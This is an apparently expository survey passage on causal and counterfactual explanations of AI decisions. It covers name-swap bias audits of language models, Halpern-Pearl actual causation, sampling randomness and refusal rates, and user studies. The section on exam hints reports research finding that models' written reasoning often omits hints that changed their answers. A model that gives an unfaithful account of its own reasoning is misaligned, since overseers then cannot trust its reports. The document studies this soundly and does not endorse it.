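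| Model | Gap in percentage points (95% interval) | Pairs where only the White name got a yes | Pairs where only the Black name got a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) | 953 | 443 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | 1,460 | 2,183 |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | −0.16 (−0.61 to 0.27) | 1,382 | 1,421 |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | 511 | 895 |

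GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured White names. Of the 13 later models, seven clearly favoured Black names, two favoured them by margins that were not significant after correction for testing many models, and four had no clear gap. Gao and colleagues conclude that the bias has reversed between generations of models. Since the older generation consists of a single model, the evidence that several recent models favour Black names is stronger than the evidence for a general reversal.

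Gao and colleagues changed the text of the first and last name in the profile. They did not change anyone's race or measure what race, if any, the models associated with each name. The audit therefore supports the claim that replacing names from one list with names from the other changed the models' answers by these amounts.

Names can suggest more than race. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns that a name rarely signals a single attribute, and *Bias in the Tails* (2026), another name-swapping study, uses racial labels only as shorthand for the signals that names carry. If some names on the Black list also suggest a lower social class, the audit can't show which association affected the answer. The audit also leaves out differences in schools, addresses and careers that might go with race among real applicants.

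The average gap can hide effects in individual cases. GPT-oss-120b's answer differed between the two names in 2,803 pairs (11.7%), but these differences nearly cancelled out, leaving almost no average gap. Some may have had nothing to do with race, because two White names might also have received different answers. Comparing names within each list would show how often that happens.

Keeping the rest of an application fixed is also easy to get wrong. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, changed only names in applications for jobs and loans and in descriptions of emergency patients. Across five models, they found no clear difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons. But in a side test of reworded instructions, one version seemed to produce a large bias, with average ratings of 3.01 for Black names and 3.43 for White names on a scale from 1 to 5. The schedule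 for assigning names had attached Black names to weaker applications. When they gave every application the same number of names from each group, the averages were 3.23 for Black names and 3.17 for White names.

Their audit also had the problem of unusual inputs. When the models ranked four copies of an application that differed only in the name, they always gave all four the same rank. When asked in an open question what the request was for, the models described 89% of these sets as tests of fairness or bias. Employers seldom receive four identical applications, so equal ranks in this task are weak evidence of how a model ranks real candidates. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also used applications of varying quality and balanced the names across them, and the models described only 2% of those sets as tests. This made the task more realistic, but the researchers now had to estimate the effect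 of a name by comparing averages over many sets, because no single set changed only the name.

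## Inputs that matter only together or that back each other up

A field can play a part in a decision even when changing that field alone leaves the output the same. Suppose a lender's software refuses an application if either of two warning flags is on, one for a missed payment and one for an address that the lender can't confirm. If an applicant has both flags on, turning off either one alone changes nothing, because the other is still on. Turning off both produces an approval.

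Another lender's software refuses only if both flags are on. For the same applicant, turning off either flag is then enough for an approval.

| Missed-payment flag | Address flag | Either-flag rule | Both-flags rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | refuse | refuse |
| off | on | refuse | approve |
| on | off | refuse | approve |
| off | off | approve | approve |

If we test each flag by changing it and keeping the other at its actual value, both flags are causes under the both-flags rule and neither is a cause under the either-flag rule. This is odd, because each flag is enough for a refusal by itself only under the either-flag rule. Baron would call the two flags parts of a cause, since changing them together reverses the decision. Under the either-flag rule, a Granger-style score that masks one flag at a time would give both flags zero, just as retraining gave zero to two copies of the same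 salary figure.

The same pattern can hide discrimination. Suppose Alex's bank refuses anyone who scores below 225,000 and also anyone with a particular entry in the race field. Alex scores 200,000 and has that entry. Changing the race field alone wouldn't get him the loan, so the bank can truthfully tell him it would have refused him anyway.

### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's account of actual causation can deal with such cases. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, compares three versions of it, which all use the same steps:

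1. Check that the candidate cause and the outcome both actually happened.
2. Look for another value of the candidate that would have prevented the outcome, under some allowed setting of the other variables.
3. Check that no smaller part of the candidate passes the first two steps.

The last step removes irrelevant additions. Without it, as Halpern notes, if dropping a lit cigarette causes a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing also counts as a cause. The step would also remove shoe size from the groups of inputs that satisfy Baron's definition.

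The versions differ in the settings they allow in step 2. The original version (2001) and an update (2005) let other variables take values they didn't actually have, provided the outcome would still have happened under that setting if the candidate had kept its actual value. To test the missed-payment flag under the either-flag rule, we can therefore suppose the address flag is off. The software then refuses if the missed-payment flag is on and approves if it is off, so the missed-payment flag is a cause. By the same argument, the address flag is also a cause.

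Halpern's modified version (2015) lets us hold other variables only at their actual values. The address flag is on, and while it stays on, changing the missed-payment flag doesn't change the output. Neither flag is a cause by itself, but the pair is, and each flag is part of that cause. Under the both-flags rule, all three versions count each flag as a cause.

For the flags, this disagreement is mostly about words. Halpern says that what people call causes often correspond to parts of causes in the modified version. He proves that every such part is a cause in the two earlier versions.

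The earlier versions can count too many things as causes, including some that the modified version rejects. Halpern discusses a lamp with three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1. The lamp is on if at least two switches match. Switch A is at 1, and B and C are both at −1, so A seems to have nothing to do with the light. But if B were at 1, the lamp would be on with A at 1 and off with A at 0, so the earlier versions call A a cause. The modified version does not, because it keeps B and C at −1, and the lamp then stays on wherever A is set.

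### Programs with the same outputs and different causes

Halpern's definition also applies to the steps between cause and effect. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Most people say Suzy's throw was the cause, although the bottle would have broken without it.

Software can work the same way. Suppose a program for the either-flag rule reads the missed-payment flag first and, if it is on, refuses the application without reading the address flag. We can add a variable for whether the address check triggered the refusal. In this case it did not. If we hold that variable fixed and turn off the missed-payment flag, the program approves the application. The missed-payment flag is therefore a cause, and the address flag is not even part of one.

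Someone who can only enter applications and read the decisions can't tell this program from one that always checks both flags. Running the model shows how its output depends on its inputs, but the actual causes of that output may also depend on how the model computes it.

An input can be an actual cause even when changing it never affects the output. In *Causal Explanations and XAI*, Beckers imagines a hiring process in which Billy rejects all religious applicants and Cindy rejects all others. Either rejection is final, so nobody gets the job, and changing only an applicant's religion makes no difference. Yet Billy rejected a religious applicant because of their religion. Cindy did not reject that applicant, and if we hold her decision fixed while changing the applicant's religion, the applicant gets the job. Religion is therefore a cause under Halpern's modified definition, and also under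 the different definition Beckers uses.

These verdicts depend on which steps we represent as variables. Suppose the software for the either-flag rule records one of three reasons for a refusal: "payment only", "address only" or "both". If we hold the first two reasons at "not recorded" and turn off the missed-payment flag, no reason for refusal remains, so that flag counts as a cause by itself. Halpern gives a parallel example about a forest fire and defends the result, arguing that including such variables means we care how the outcome came about. But the test relies on a state in which the address flag is on and the software fails to record it. No application would produce that state, though an engineer could force the program into it.

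### The degree of responsibility

Calling something a cause doesn't tell us how close it came to deciding the outcome. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a cause's degree of responsibility as

1 / (1 + N)

where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, every vote for the winner was decisive, so N is 0 and each of those voters has responsibility 1. If the result is 11 to 0, five other voters must switch before one vote becomes decisive, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people assign responsibility. It isn't a measure of moral responsibility, because it ignores intentions and the other actions a person could have taken.

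Under the either-flag rule, a flag becomes decisive after one change, turning off the other flag, so each flag has responsibility 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Under the both-flags rule, each flag is already decisive, so each has responsibility 1.

Shapley values don't distinguish the either-flag rule from the both-flags rule. If we treat a flag that hasn't yet joined as off, each flag gets half the credit under both rules. The first flag to join causes the refusal under the either-flag rule, and the second does under the both-flags rule. Each flag joins first in one of the two possible orders and second in the other, so its average credit is one half in both cases.

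*Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (Bertossi, 2020) adapts responsibility to the inputs of a classifier. An input value's score is 1 divided by the size of the smallest irreducible change that includes it and reverses the output. This also gives each flag 1/2 under the either-flag rule and shoe size 0. Bertossi proved that for some classifiers that run quickly, deciding whether a score is above a given threshold is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every large case.

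### Necessary and sufficient inputs

Each flag is necessary but not sufficient for the refusal under the both-flags rule, and sufficient but not necessary under the either-flag rule.

One model can contain both patterns. Kommiya Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, give an example that returns 1 if

0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ ≥ 0.5

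and all three inputs are 1, for a total of 0.6. Changing x₁ to 0 lowers the total to 0.2 and changes the output, so x₁ is necessary. Changing only x₂ or only x₃ leaves the total at 0.5, which is still enough, so these two back each other up. None of the three is sufficient alone. The degree of responsibility is 1 for x₁ and 1/2 for each of the others.

Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues argue that counterfactual explanations focus on necessary inputs, and feature scores such as LIME and SHAP on sufficient ones. That description doesn't quite fit SHAP, because Shapley values give the flags equal credit under both rules.

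They tested the difference on three public data sets, two with eight inputs (Adult-Income and LendingClub) and one with 20 (German-Credit), using 200 cases from each. LIME and SHAP first ranked the inputs by importance. They measured how necessary a top-ranked input was by searching for counterfactuals that changed only that input. To measure how sufficient it was, they kept it fixed, let all the other inputs change, and recorded how much less often the search succeeded. They used both Wachter and colleagues' search and DiCE, which looks for several varied counterfactuals at once.

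On German-Credit, changing only one of the three top-ranked inputs produced fewer than half of the requested counterfactuals, and often under 30%, while changing the inputs outside the top three produced almost all of them. LendingClub had one dominant input, a loan grade that the lender assigns. LIME usually ranked this grade first, and changing LIME's top-ranked input nearly always reversed the decision when the search needed only one counterfactual. But even LendingClub's top input scored below 20% for sufficiency with DiCE, and sufficiency was close to zero on the other two data sets.

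Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues also studied a model with 222 inputs that predicts whether emergency patients will be admitted to hospital. Changing the input LIME ranked third produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing the one it ranked first or second. For about 26% of the patients, the third-ranked input was the triage nurse's rating of the case's severity.

The experiments are good evidence that a high importance score doesn't mean changing the input would change the output, but weaker evidence that the rankings are wrong. On German-Credit, they compared changing one input with changing 17. The necessity measure also counts distinct counterfactuals as a share of the number requested, which was up to eight. An input with two possible values can supply just one counterfactual, so it can't score above 12.5% when eight are requested, even if changing it always reverses the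 decision.

### Beckers's definitions and independent inputs

If some inputs affect others, there is more than one way for a set of values to be sufficient. *Causal Explanations and XAI* distinguishes three:

- **Weak sufficiency:** the output follows if we set these values and leave everything else to its usual causes.
- **Direct sufficiency:** the output follows whatever values the other variables take.
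- **Strong sufficiency:** the output follows as long as nobody interferes with certain named variables, which carry the effect.

Beckers defines a sufficient explanation using strong sufficiency, so the explanation has to list the variables people must leave alone. A counterfactual explanation combines two sufficient explanations, one for the actual output and one for a different output. Both hold the same variables fixed and leave the same ones alone. For the applicant whose savings depend on salary, the explanation is that the salary was $75,000 rather than $85,000, with the initial deposit fixed at $2,500 and savings left to follow from salary.

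Beckers defines an actual cause as part of a sufficient explanation that contains nothing unnecessary, where at least one other value in its place would not have done as well. Under the either-flag rule, each flag is a cause by this definition, because it is enough for a refusal when it is on but not when it is off.

Approvals can have the same structure. One of Beckers's applicants has a salary of $250,000 and savings of $125,000, of which $50,000 was the initial deposit. The loan rule requires a score of 225,000, and either the salary or the savings alone is enough to reach it. No change in salary would lead to a refusal, since the deposit by itself is worth 250,000 points. But a salary of $250,000 rather than $200,000 is still an actual cause of the approval, because $200,000 would not have been enough by itself. This would matter if the applicant planned to take a job at $200,000 and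 spend their savings.

Beckers proves that if no input affects another, the three kinds of sufficiency are equivalent. It also makes no difference in that case whether a counterfactual holds the other inputs fixed or lets them respond, and every part of a sufficient explanation that contains nothing unnecessary is an actual cause. Beckers presents these results as a warning, because methods that assume independence can't express distinctions that matter for advice. The results are convenient for someone testing only the software, since changing one field normally leaves the others as they were. But the difference between necessary and sufficient inputs remains, as the two flags show.

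### Five types of counterfactual explanation

In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) consider nine properties one might want in an explanation method and prove that no method can have them all. For example, no method can always find a part of the actual input such that replacing it with any other values would change the decision.

They illustrate this with a program that chooses where to take a friend. On a freezing day, it chooses the cinema for a friend who likes reading. The friend would have gone to the beach if it had been hot, but would not necessarily have gone somewhere else if it had not been freezing, because the program also chooses the cinema on a mild day. Changing the friend's favourite activity doesn't guarantee a different choice either, since the program also sends climbers to the cinema on freezing days.

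The properties lead to five types of explanation. Two identify values in the actual input whose absence would guarantee a different decision, either for one case or for every case with the same decision. The other three identify new values that would lead to a different decision, with varying guarantees. Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods produce the type with the weakest guarantee, which is only that the new values would change the decision if the rest of the input stayed the same. This guarantee is enough for a causal claim under Woodward's definition, which requires only one change that makes a difference.

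The stronger types are more informative, but they don't always exist. Under the both-flags rule, turning off the missed-payment flag guarantees approval for anyone. Under the either-flag rule, neither flag is necessary for a refusal, so no explanation of that general kind exists.

### Computing the causes of a neural network's output

Finding every actual cause of a neural network's output means searching a very large number of combinations. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) gives a method for finding them all under Halpern's modified definition. The method needs the network and a causal model of its inputs, which must all be yes-or-no variables.

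In one loan example, a network gives an applicant a risk score of 0.66, above the cut-off of 0.5. Changing the applicant's negative cashflow leaves the decision the same, because in the causal model that change also gives the applicant an unsecured exposure. If the exposure stays at its actual value, the same change brings the score below the cut-off, so negative cashflow is a cause.

For each candidate cause, every other variable can either stay at its actual value or respond to the change. The method leaves these choices open and uses bound propagation to calculate limits on the network's possible outputs. If every output within the limits leaves the decision unchanged, the method discards all combinations of these choices at once. If every output reverses the decision, it has found a cause. Otherwise, it picks one variable and repeats the calculation twice, once with that variable held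 at its actual value and once with it responding to the change, which is called branch-and-bound. It tries small candidates first and skips any that contain a cause it has already found.

The researchers tested it on artificial causal models, with nine runs for each size and a limit of 180 seconds per run.

| Variables | Median time for the new method | Median time for trying every combination |
|---|---|---|
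| 20 | 5.8 seconds | 92.0 seconds |
| 22 | 6.7 seconds | no run finished |
| 28 | 34.5 seconds | no run finished |
| 30 | 122.3 seconds (a third of runs unfinished) | no run finished |
| 34 | no run finished | no run finished |

The size of the network made little difference to the time, but in the worst case the number of combinations triples with each extra variable, reaching 3²⁸, or about 23 trillion, for 28 variables. Auditing the network alone is a much smaller task, because if the inputs don't affect one another, holding a variable fixed is the same as letting it respond. That leaves 2²⁸ possible inputs, or about 268 million.

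The method found more than one minimal cause in 68.7% of the 115 runs that finished. Of the 10,885 causes it found, only 52 consisted of a single variable, and about 40% contained more than eight. A tester who changed one input at a time would have missed nearly all of these causes. The networks and causal models were artificial, so the proportions could be very different for a real lender.

Strobel and colleagues also trained a network to select American households for a review of their food assistance. It had 20 inputs, ten of which follow from the other ten under federal regulations. The method took a median of 4.6 seconds to find all the causes for a selected household. When the researchers treated the inputs as independent, the median number of causes rose from 23 to 50, and they classed 14.9% of the causes found this way as spurious under the regulations. The label "spurious" applies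 to the households' circumstances, but the network does respond when these inputs change, so an auditor would still want to know about these causes.

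## Outputs that are sampled at random

The argument that changing an input reveals a cause of the output assumes that the model always returns the same output for the same inputs, which chatbots usually don't. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and a program called a sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt may therefore get a refusal the first time and a helpful answer the second.

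### One answer to each prompt

Suppose a model refuses a prompt with probability 0.6 and refuses an edited version with probability 0.4. A tester collects one answer to each. The probability that one is a refusal and the other is not is

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

But two answers to the original prompt already differ with probability

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48

When answers are sampled at random, a tester who compares a single answer to each prompt is almost as likely to see a difference if the edit does nothing. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) make this objection in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* and recommend collecting many answers to each prompt. Their test measures how similar in meaning the answers to the original prompt are to one another and to the answers to the edited prompt. It then shuffles all the answers between the two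 groups many times to see how often chance alone produces as large a gap.

A tester can compare the refusal rates for the two prompts. With 30 answers to each prompt, the estimated difference has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points, too wide to detect a true difference of 20. With 100 answers to each, the margin is about 14 points.

Another approach is to remove the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, as Gao and colleagues did in their name-swap audit. Temperature controls how strongly the sampler favours likely tokens, and at zero the sampler always picks the most likely one. If the decision to refuse depends on a single token, the model will then always refuse the original prompt and never refuse the edited one. The edit seems to reverse every answer, although at the normal setting it lowers the refusal rate by only 20 points. An edit that lowers the rate from 0.9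 to 0.6 would seem to have no effect. The result is correct for a model that runs at temperature zero, but most users get answers from a model that runs at a higher temperature.

Temperature zero doesn't always remove the variation either. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four fairly small models on 876 harmful prompts, using five random seeds (the numbers that start a random number generator) at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 runs. At temperature zero, 5% to 12% still did, which Larsen attributes partly to rounding in the hardware and partly to inconsistent labelling. Most prompts got the same label every time, so a refusal probability near one half, such as 0.6, is typical only of borderline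 requests.

### The average effect and this particular answer

Repeated sampling can establish that an edit lowers the refusal rate from 60% to 40%. But a user who was refused may want to know whether the edit would have prevented that particular refusal. To answer this, we have to specify how the random draws that produced the refusal correspond to the draws that would have been made with the edit.

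A simple sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose the model refuses the original prompt if the number is below 0.6 and the edited prompt if it is below 0.4. If both prompts get the same number, the answers differ only when that number is between 0.4 and 0.6, which happens in 20% of runs.

Now suppose the sampler assigns the lowest numbers to the likelier option. Refusal is likelier for the original prompt, so numbers below 0.6 still produce a refusal and the rest produce compliance. Compliance is likelier for the edited prompt, so numbers below 0.6 produce compliance and the rest produce a refusal. If both prompts use the same draw, the answers differ in every run.

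| How the draws correspond | Refusal becomes compliance | Compliance becomes refusal | All runs reversed | Share of refusals the edit would have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same draw, refusal always has the lowest numbers | 20% | 0% | 20% | 33% |
| separate draws | 36% | 16% | 52% | 60% |
| same draw, likelier option has the lowest numbers | 60% | 40% | 100% | 100% |

All three rows give refusal rates of 60% and 40%, so we can't determine which row is right from separate answers to the two prompts, however many we sample. At least 20% of runs must be reversed, because the refusal rate falls by 20 percentage points. This minimum is the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses it to measure how much removing an object from an image changes a model's answer.

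When a model's answer is sampled, what an edit does and what it would have done on this occasion are separate questions, as they were for the pressure gauge whose reading included an error. The distinction made little difference for a deterministic model.

### Recording the random draws

The software's owner can settle the second question by recording u, all the random numbers the sampler used. The output is then ŷ := f(x, u), where x is the prompt, and is fixed again once x and u are given. A tester can hold u at its recorded value, change the prompt and see whether this answer would have been different, just as one holds the salary field fixed while changing the savings field.

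Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, built a system that does this. Their sampler gives each possible token t a random number u(t) from the Gumbel distribution, a curve often used to describe the largest of many values, and picks the token with the highest total:

log p(t) + u(t)

Over many runs, this picks each token t with frequency p(t). In the refusal example, suppose the draws are 0.3 for refusal and 0.5 for compliance. The totals for the original prompt are log 0.6 + 0.3 = −0.21 and log 0.4 + 0.5 = −0.42, so the model refuses. With the same draws, the totals for the edited prompt are −0.62 and −0.01, so the model complies, and the edit would have prevented this refusal. If the draw for refusal had been 1.5, the model would have refused both prompts.

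With only two options, this sampler matches the first row of the table. In general, it replaces a chosen token only with one whose probability has risen relative to the chosen token's. This property, which Chatzi and colleagues call counterfactual stability, tends to keep the new text close to the old.

In one demonstration, a model wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds treasure on an island that begins to fade away when she touches the gold. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and let the model continue with the recorded draws. The new text matched the old for more than a sentence, but then Maeve wished for her lost love to return, and he did. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of the ship changed only the end of the last sentence. With fresh draws, the story about Maeve diverged after a few words, and nobody could have told how much of the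 difference was due to the name.

Chatzi and colleagues recorded the state of the random number generator at every step. They needed this because the model resumed in the middle of the text, and reusing the seed would have restarted the generator from its first draw. Their system matches draws to tokens by position, though other ways of matching them are possible. If an edit makes the new answer one word longer near the start, every later draw applies to a different part of the sentence.

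They also had a model invent census records for 114 people, then changed each person's sex and regenerated the rest of the record. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when their sex was changed to female, and most women's stayed the same or rose when theirs was changed to male. The men and women in the original records had the same median income, so comparing the medians would not have revealed this effect. The result describes how the model writes census records, not what causes real people's incomes.

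In a separate test, Chatzi and colleagues compared the Gumbel sampler with one that divides the range from 0 to 1 into sections, one for each token in a fixed order. Each section is as long as its token's current probability. The sampler draws a single number from the range and picks the token whose section contains it. Both samplers kept the new text closer to the original than fresh draws did, and the Gumbel sampler kept it closest. The two samplers give every token the same probability but different answers about what the model would have written, so for a system that uses one of them, only that sampler gives the right answer.

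### Inferring draws that nobody recorded

Usually we have only the text, not the random numbers used to sample it. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) generate random numbers that would have led the model to choose each token, then reuse them to generate a new text with a changed model. This gives a range of possible answers rather than one. If we know only that the model refused, the inferred numbers give a one-third chance that the edit would have prevented the refusal. The probability of a refusal under the edited prompt is therefore two-thirds for this run, compared with 0.4 for runs in general. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the method always raises the probability of the token that actually occurred.

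Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to look for side effects of changes to a model's internal workings. One change was meant only to make GPT2-XL place the Louvre in Rome. Edits of this type changed about 10% to 15% of the text in ordinary sentences generated from Wikipedia prompts, less than the other techniques did. The Louvre edit moved the museum to Rome in about 55% of 75 sentences that had placed it in Paris. Other details often changed too. In one sentence, the museum's founding date moved from 1308 to 1108 and its founder became a pope.

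These comparisons are more informative than comparing two unrelated samples, but they depend on the assumption that the sampler uses Gumbel noise. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that two causal models can predict the same result for every intervention but different counterfactuals. They defend the Gumbel assumption because it is simple and has long been used in research on how people choose between options. Those are good reasons to adopt it as a convention, but they are not evidence that the sampler behind a given text works that way. The assumption matters less in *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which uses recovered noise to control how closely generated student writing resembles a reference text.

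### Matching claims to Pearl's levels

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies Pearl's three levels to research on the inside of language models. Its main example, refusal, concerns activations, which are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output.

| Level | What researchers ask or do | What they can conclude |
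|---|---|---|
| association | check whether certain activations predict refusal | one can tell from this layer of the network whether the model will refuse |
| intervention | replace the activations and compare refusal rates | changing this layer changes refusals under the tested conditions |
| counterfactual | take one prompt that got past the model's safeguards, and ask which change in activations would have caused a refusal | the change would have caused a refusal in this run |

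Joshi and colleagues warn that researchers often describe evidence from one level in language that suggests a higher one. In their pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable at present, because such claims require a causal model that specifies which outside factors stay fixed.

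This doubt applies fully to a sampled answer whose draws nobody recorded, as the table of reversals shows, but it is much weaker when the draws are recorded. Joshi and colleagues require the same three steps as the pressure gauge example. Recorded draws remove the need to infer the outside factors, and the software recomputes the result. Joshi and colleagues also ask what minimal record of outside factors would make counterfactual claims about a network well defined. For changes to a prompt, the answer seems to be the sampler's draws and a guarantee that the hardware rounds the same way each time.

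They also doubt claims about concepts more than claims about text. A tester can state exactly which words changed in a prompt, but a researcher who claims that the model would have refused if its "honesty" had been higher must first show that a certain pattern of activations is honesty. Recording the random draws doesn't help with that. A correct counterfactual about one prompt also doesn't establish what would happen with another.

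### Hints in exam questions

Some researchers use changed answers to check whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced it. Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark suggesting which option was correct. If the model switched to the hinted option, they inferred that it had used the hint and checked whether its reasoning mentioned doing so. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they tried six types of hint, and that the reasoning mentioned using the hint in only 25% of these switches for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

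Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. The five hints that added text to the question led to 10,276 switches to the hinted option, about 34% of those runs. A judge model classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases, while a different classification method gave 82.6%. For DeepSeek-R1, the judge's figure was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment may explain the gap.

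Some switches would have happened without a hint. Young set the temperature to zero, which reduces chance changes, but Larsen's results suggest that it doesn't eliminate them. One correction estimates the number of chance switches from the switches to options that the hint did not name. Suppose that in 1,000 questions with four options each, 200 answers switch to the hinted option and 40 switch to one of the two other alternatives. If chance changes are equally likely to go to each alternative, about 20 of the 200 switches are also due to chance. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 90 of the 200 cases, and the hint caused all 90 of those switches, the acknowledgment rate is 90 out of 180, or 50%, instead of 90 out of 200, or 45%. Running each question twice without a hint would be a better check, because chance changes probably favour the more plausible options.

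Young's sixth hint gives a rough idea of how much chance switches could matter. It moved the wrong option to the top of the list without adding any text, and produced 186 switches. The hint that claimed the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation produced 650 switches and had the lowest acknowledgment rate, 35.5%. If 186 of those 650 switches were due to chance and none of those 186 mentioned the hint, the corrected rate would be about 50%. The same correction would make little difference for the hint that produced 3,232 switches.

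Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that single samples are inadequate for causal claims about reasoning models. They had a model answer each question 100 times with a hint and 100 times without, and kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the frequency of the hinted answer by over 10 percentage points. For each, they picked one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the first few sentences of that reasoning, and let it finish 100 times. The more sentences they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint seems to have influenced many small steps in the reasoning, so its effect could persist after the researchers removed it.

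A hint that works on average may not have affected a particular run. If a model gives the hinted answer 20% of the time without the hint and 50% of the time with it, the hint changed the answer in at least 60% of the hinted runs that gave that answer. In the rest, depending on the sampler, the model might have given the same answer without the hint, so reasoning that doesn't mention it isn't necessarily leaving out a cause of the answer.

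Chance is less likely to explain larger effects. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and tests possible causes by editing the prompt, usually without any planted hint. It samples 30 answers to each version of the prompt. For their test cases, they counted an edit as changing the behaviour if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by 15 or less. They left out the cases in between, so chance is unlikely to put an edit in the wrong group.

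In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function that returned random numbers. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 answers when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". If those frequencies are close to the true probabilities, renaming the parameters would have prevented at least 96% of the mistakes, whichever sampler the model used.

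## What people conclude from counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation can be true of a model and still leave its reader with a false belief about the world. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, warns that explanations might mislead people into thinking they have causal insight. It offers no experiment to support this, and user tests are scarce. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation, only 21% of which included any user tests.

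### Advice for a friend who wants a higher salary

The most direct test is *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022). In the first experiment, 93 people advised an imaginary friend who wanted to earn more. They considered nine factors. Some plausibly raise salary, such as an advanced degree. Others are more likely to be effects of a high salary, such as renting a penthouse, and a few seem irrelevant, such as owning an office plant.

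The researchers randomly assigned the participants to three groups. One group of 30 considered the factors without hearing about any AI. Another group of 31 learned that an AI system used the factors to predict whether someone earned at least £30,000, and that it predicted Tom earned less. The other 32 learned the same and also received a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

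Participants then answered questions about each factor on a scale from 0 to 100. One question was whether they would expect people with an office plant to have a higher salary, which measures belief in an association. Another was whether they would recommend that Tom get an office plant in the hope of increasing his salary. Tešić and Hahn treat this recommendation as a measure of causal belief.

| Groups compared | Difference in expectations | Difference in recommendations |
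|---|---|---|
| no AI, and prediction only | p = 0.03 | p = 0.74 |
| prediction only, and prediction with explanation | p = 0.36 | p < 0.001 |
| no AI, and prediction with explanation | p = 0.002 | p < 0.001 |

Hearing about the prediction changed what people expected but had no clear effect on what they recommended. Adding the explanations made people more willing to recommend the factors but didn't clearly change their expectations further. Tešić and Hahn conclude that the explanations specifically affected causal beliefs. The explanations had no clear effect on recommendations about degrees or the choice between the public and private sectors (p = 0.12), perhaps because people already rated these highly. The effect came from the other seven factors, including the plant and the penthouse.

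Tešić and Hahn report a small effect size of 0.03, meaning that the groups accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings. That figure fits their test statistic only if they counted all 837 ratings (93 people times nine factors) as separate observations. One person's nine ratings probably resemble each other, so the evidence is likely weaker than the p-values indicate.

### A note about correlation

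In a second experiment with 271 people, Tešić and Hahn tested a remedy. They used the same three conditions, but half the participants in each also read a note explaining that correlation does not imply causation. For people who received explanations, the note added that the explanations described correlations the system had found, not causes of higher salaries.

Among people who didn't see the note, explanations again raised recommendations compared with the prediction alone, and again had no clear effect on expectations (p = 0.31). This time, the prediction alone also affected recommendations (p = 0.02), so explanations may not be the only influence on causal beliefs.

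The note lowered the recommendations of people who received explanations (p = 0.01), to about the level of those who had seen only a prediction. It had no clear effect on any other group or question. This is encouraging, because people became more careful about giving advice while still believing that the factors and salary were associated. But they read a reminder of the note just before answering, and some may have given the answer it suggested. The experiment also can't show how long the effect would last.

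The note's wording about correlations is not quite right either, because editing the plant entry would cause the system's prediction to change. It would be more accurate to say that changing this entry changes the prediction, but buying a plant may not change Tom's salary. Tešić and Hahn didn't test a note of that kind.

### What a recommendation measures

A recommendation is an imperfect measure of causal belief because it also depends on how much time, money or effort the action takes. Someone might suggest an office plant on a very slim chance that it helps, since it is cheap and harmless. Tešić and Hahn tried to limit this problem by telling participants, for some factors, to assume that Tom had the time and money. But these demands do affect how people respond to such advice. In a Japanese study described in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026), people tended to be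 less willing to follow advice on getting a loan if it required a larger change.

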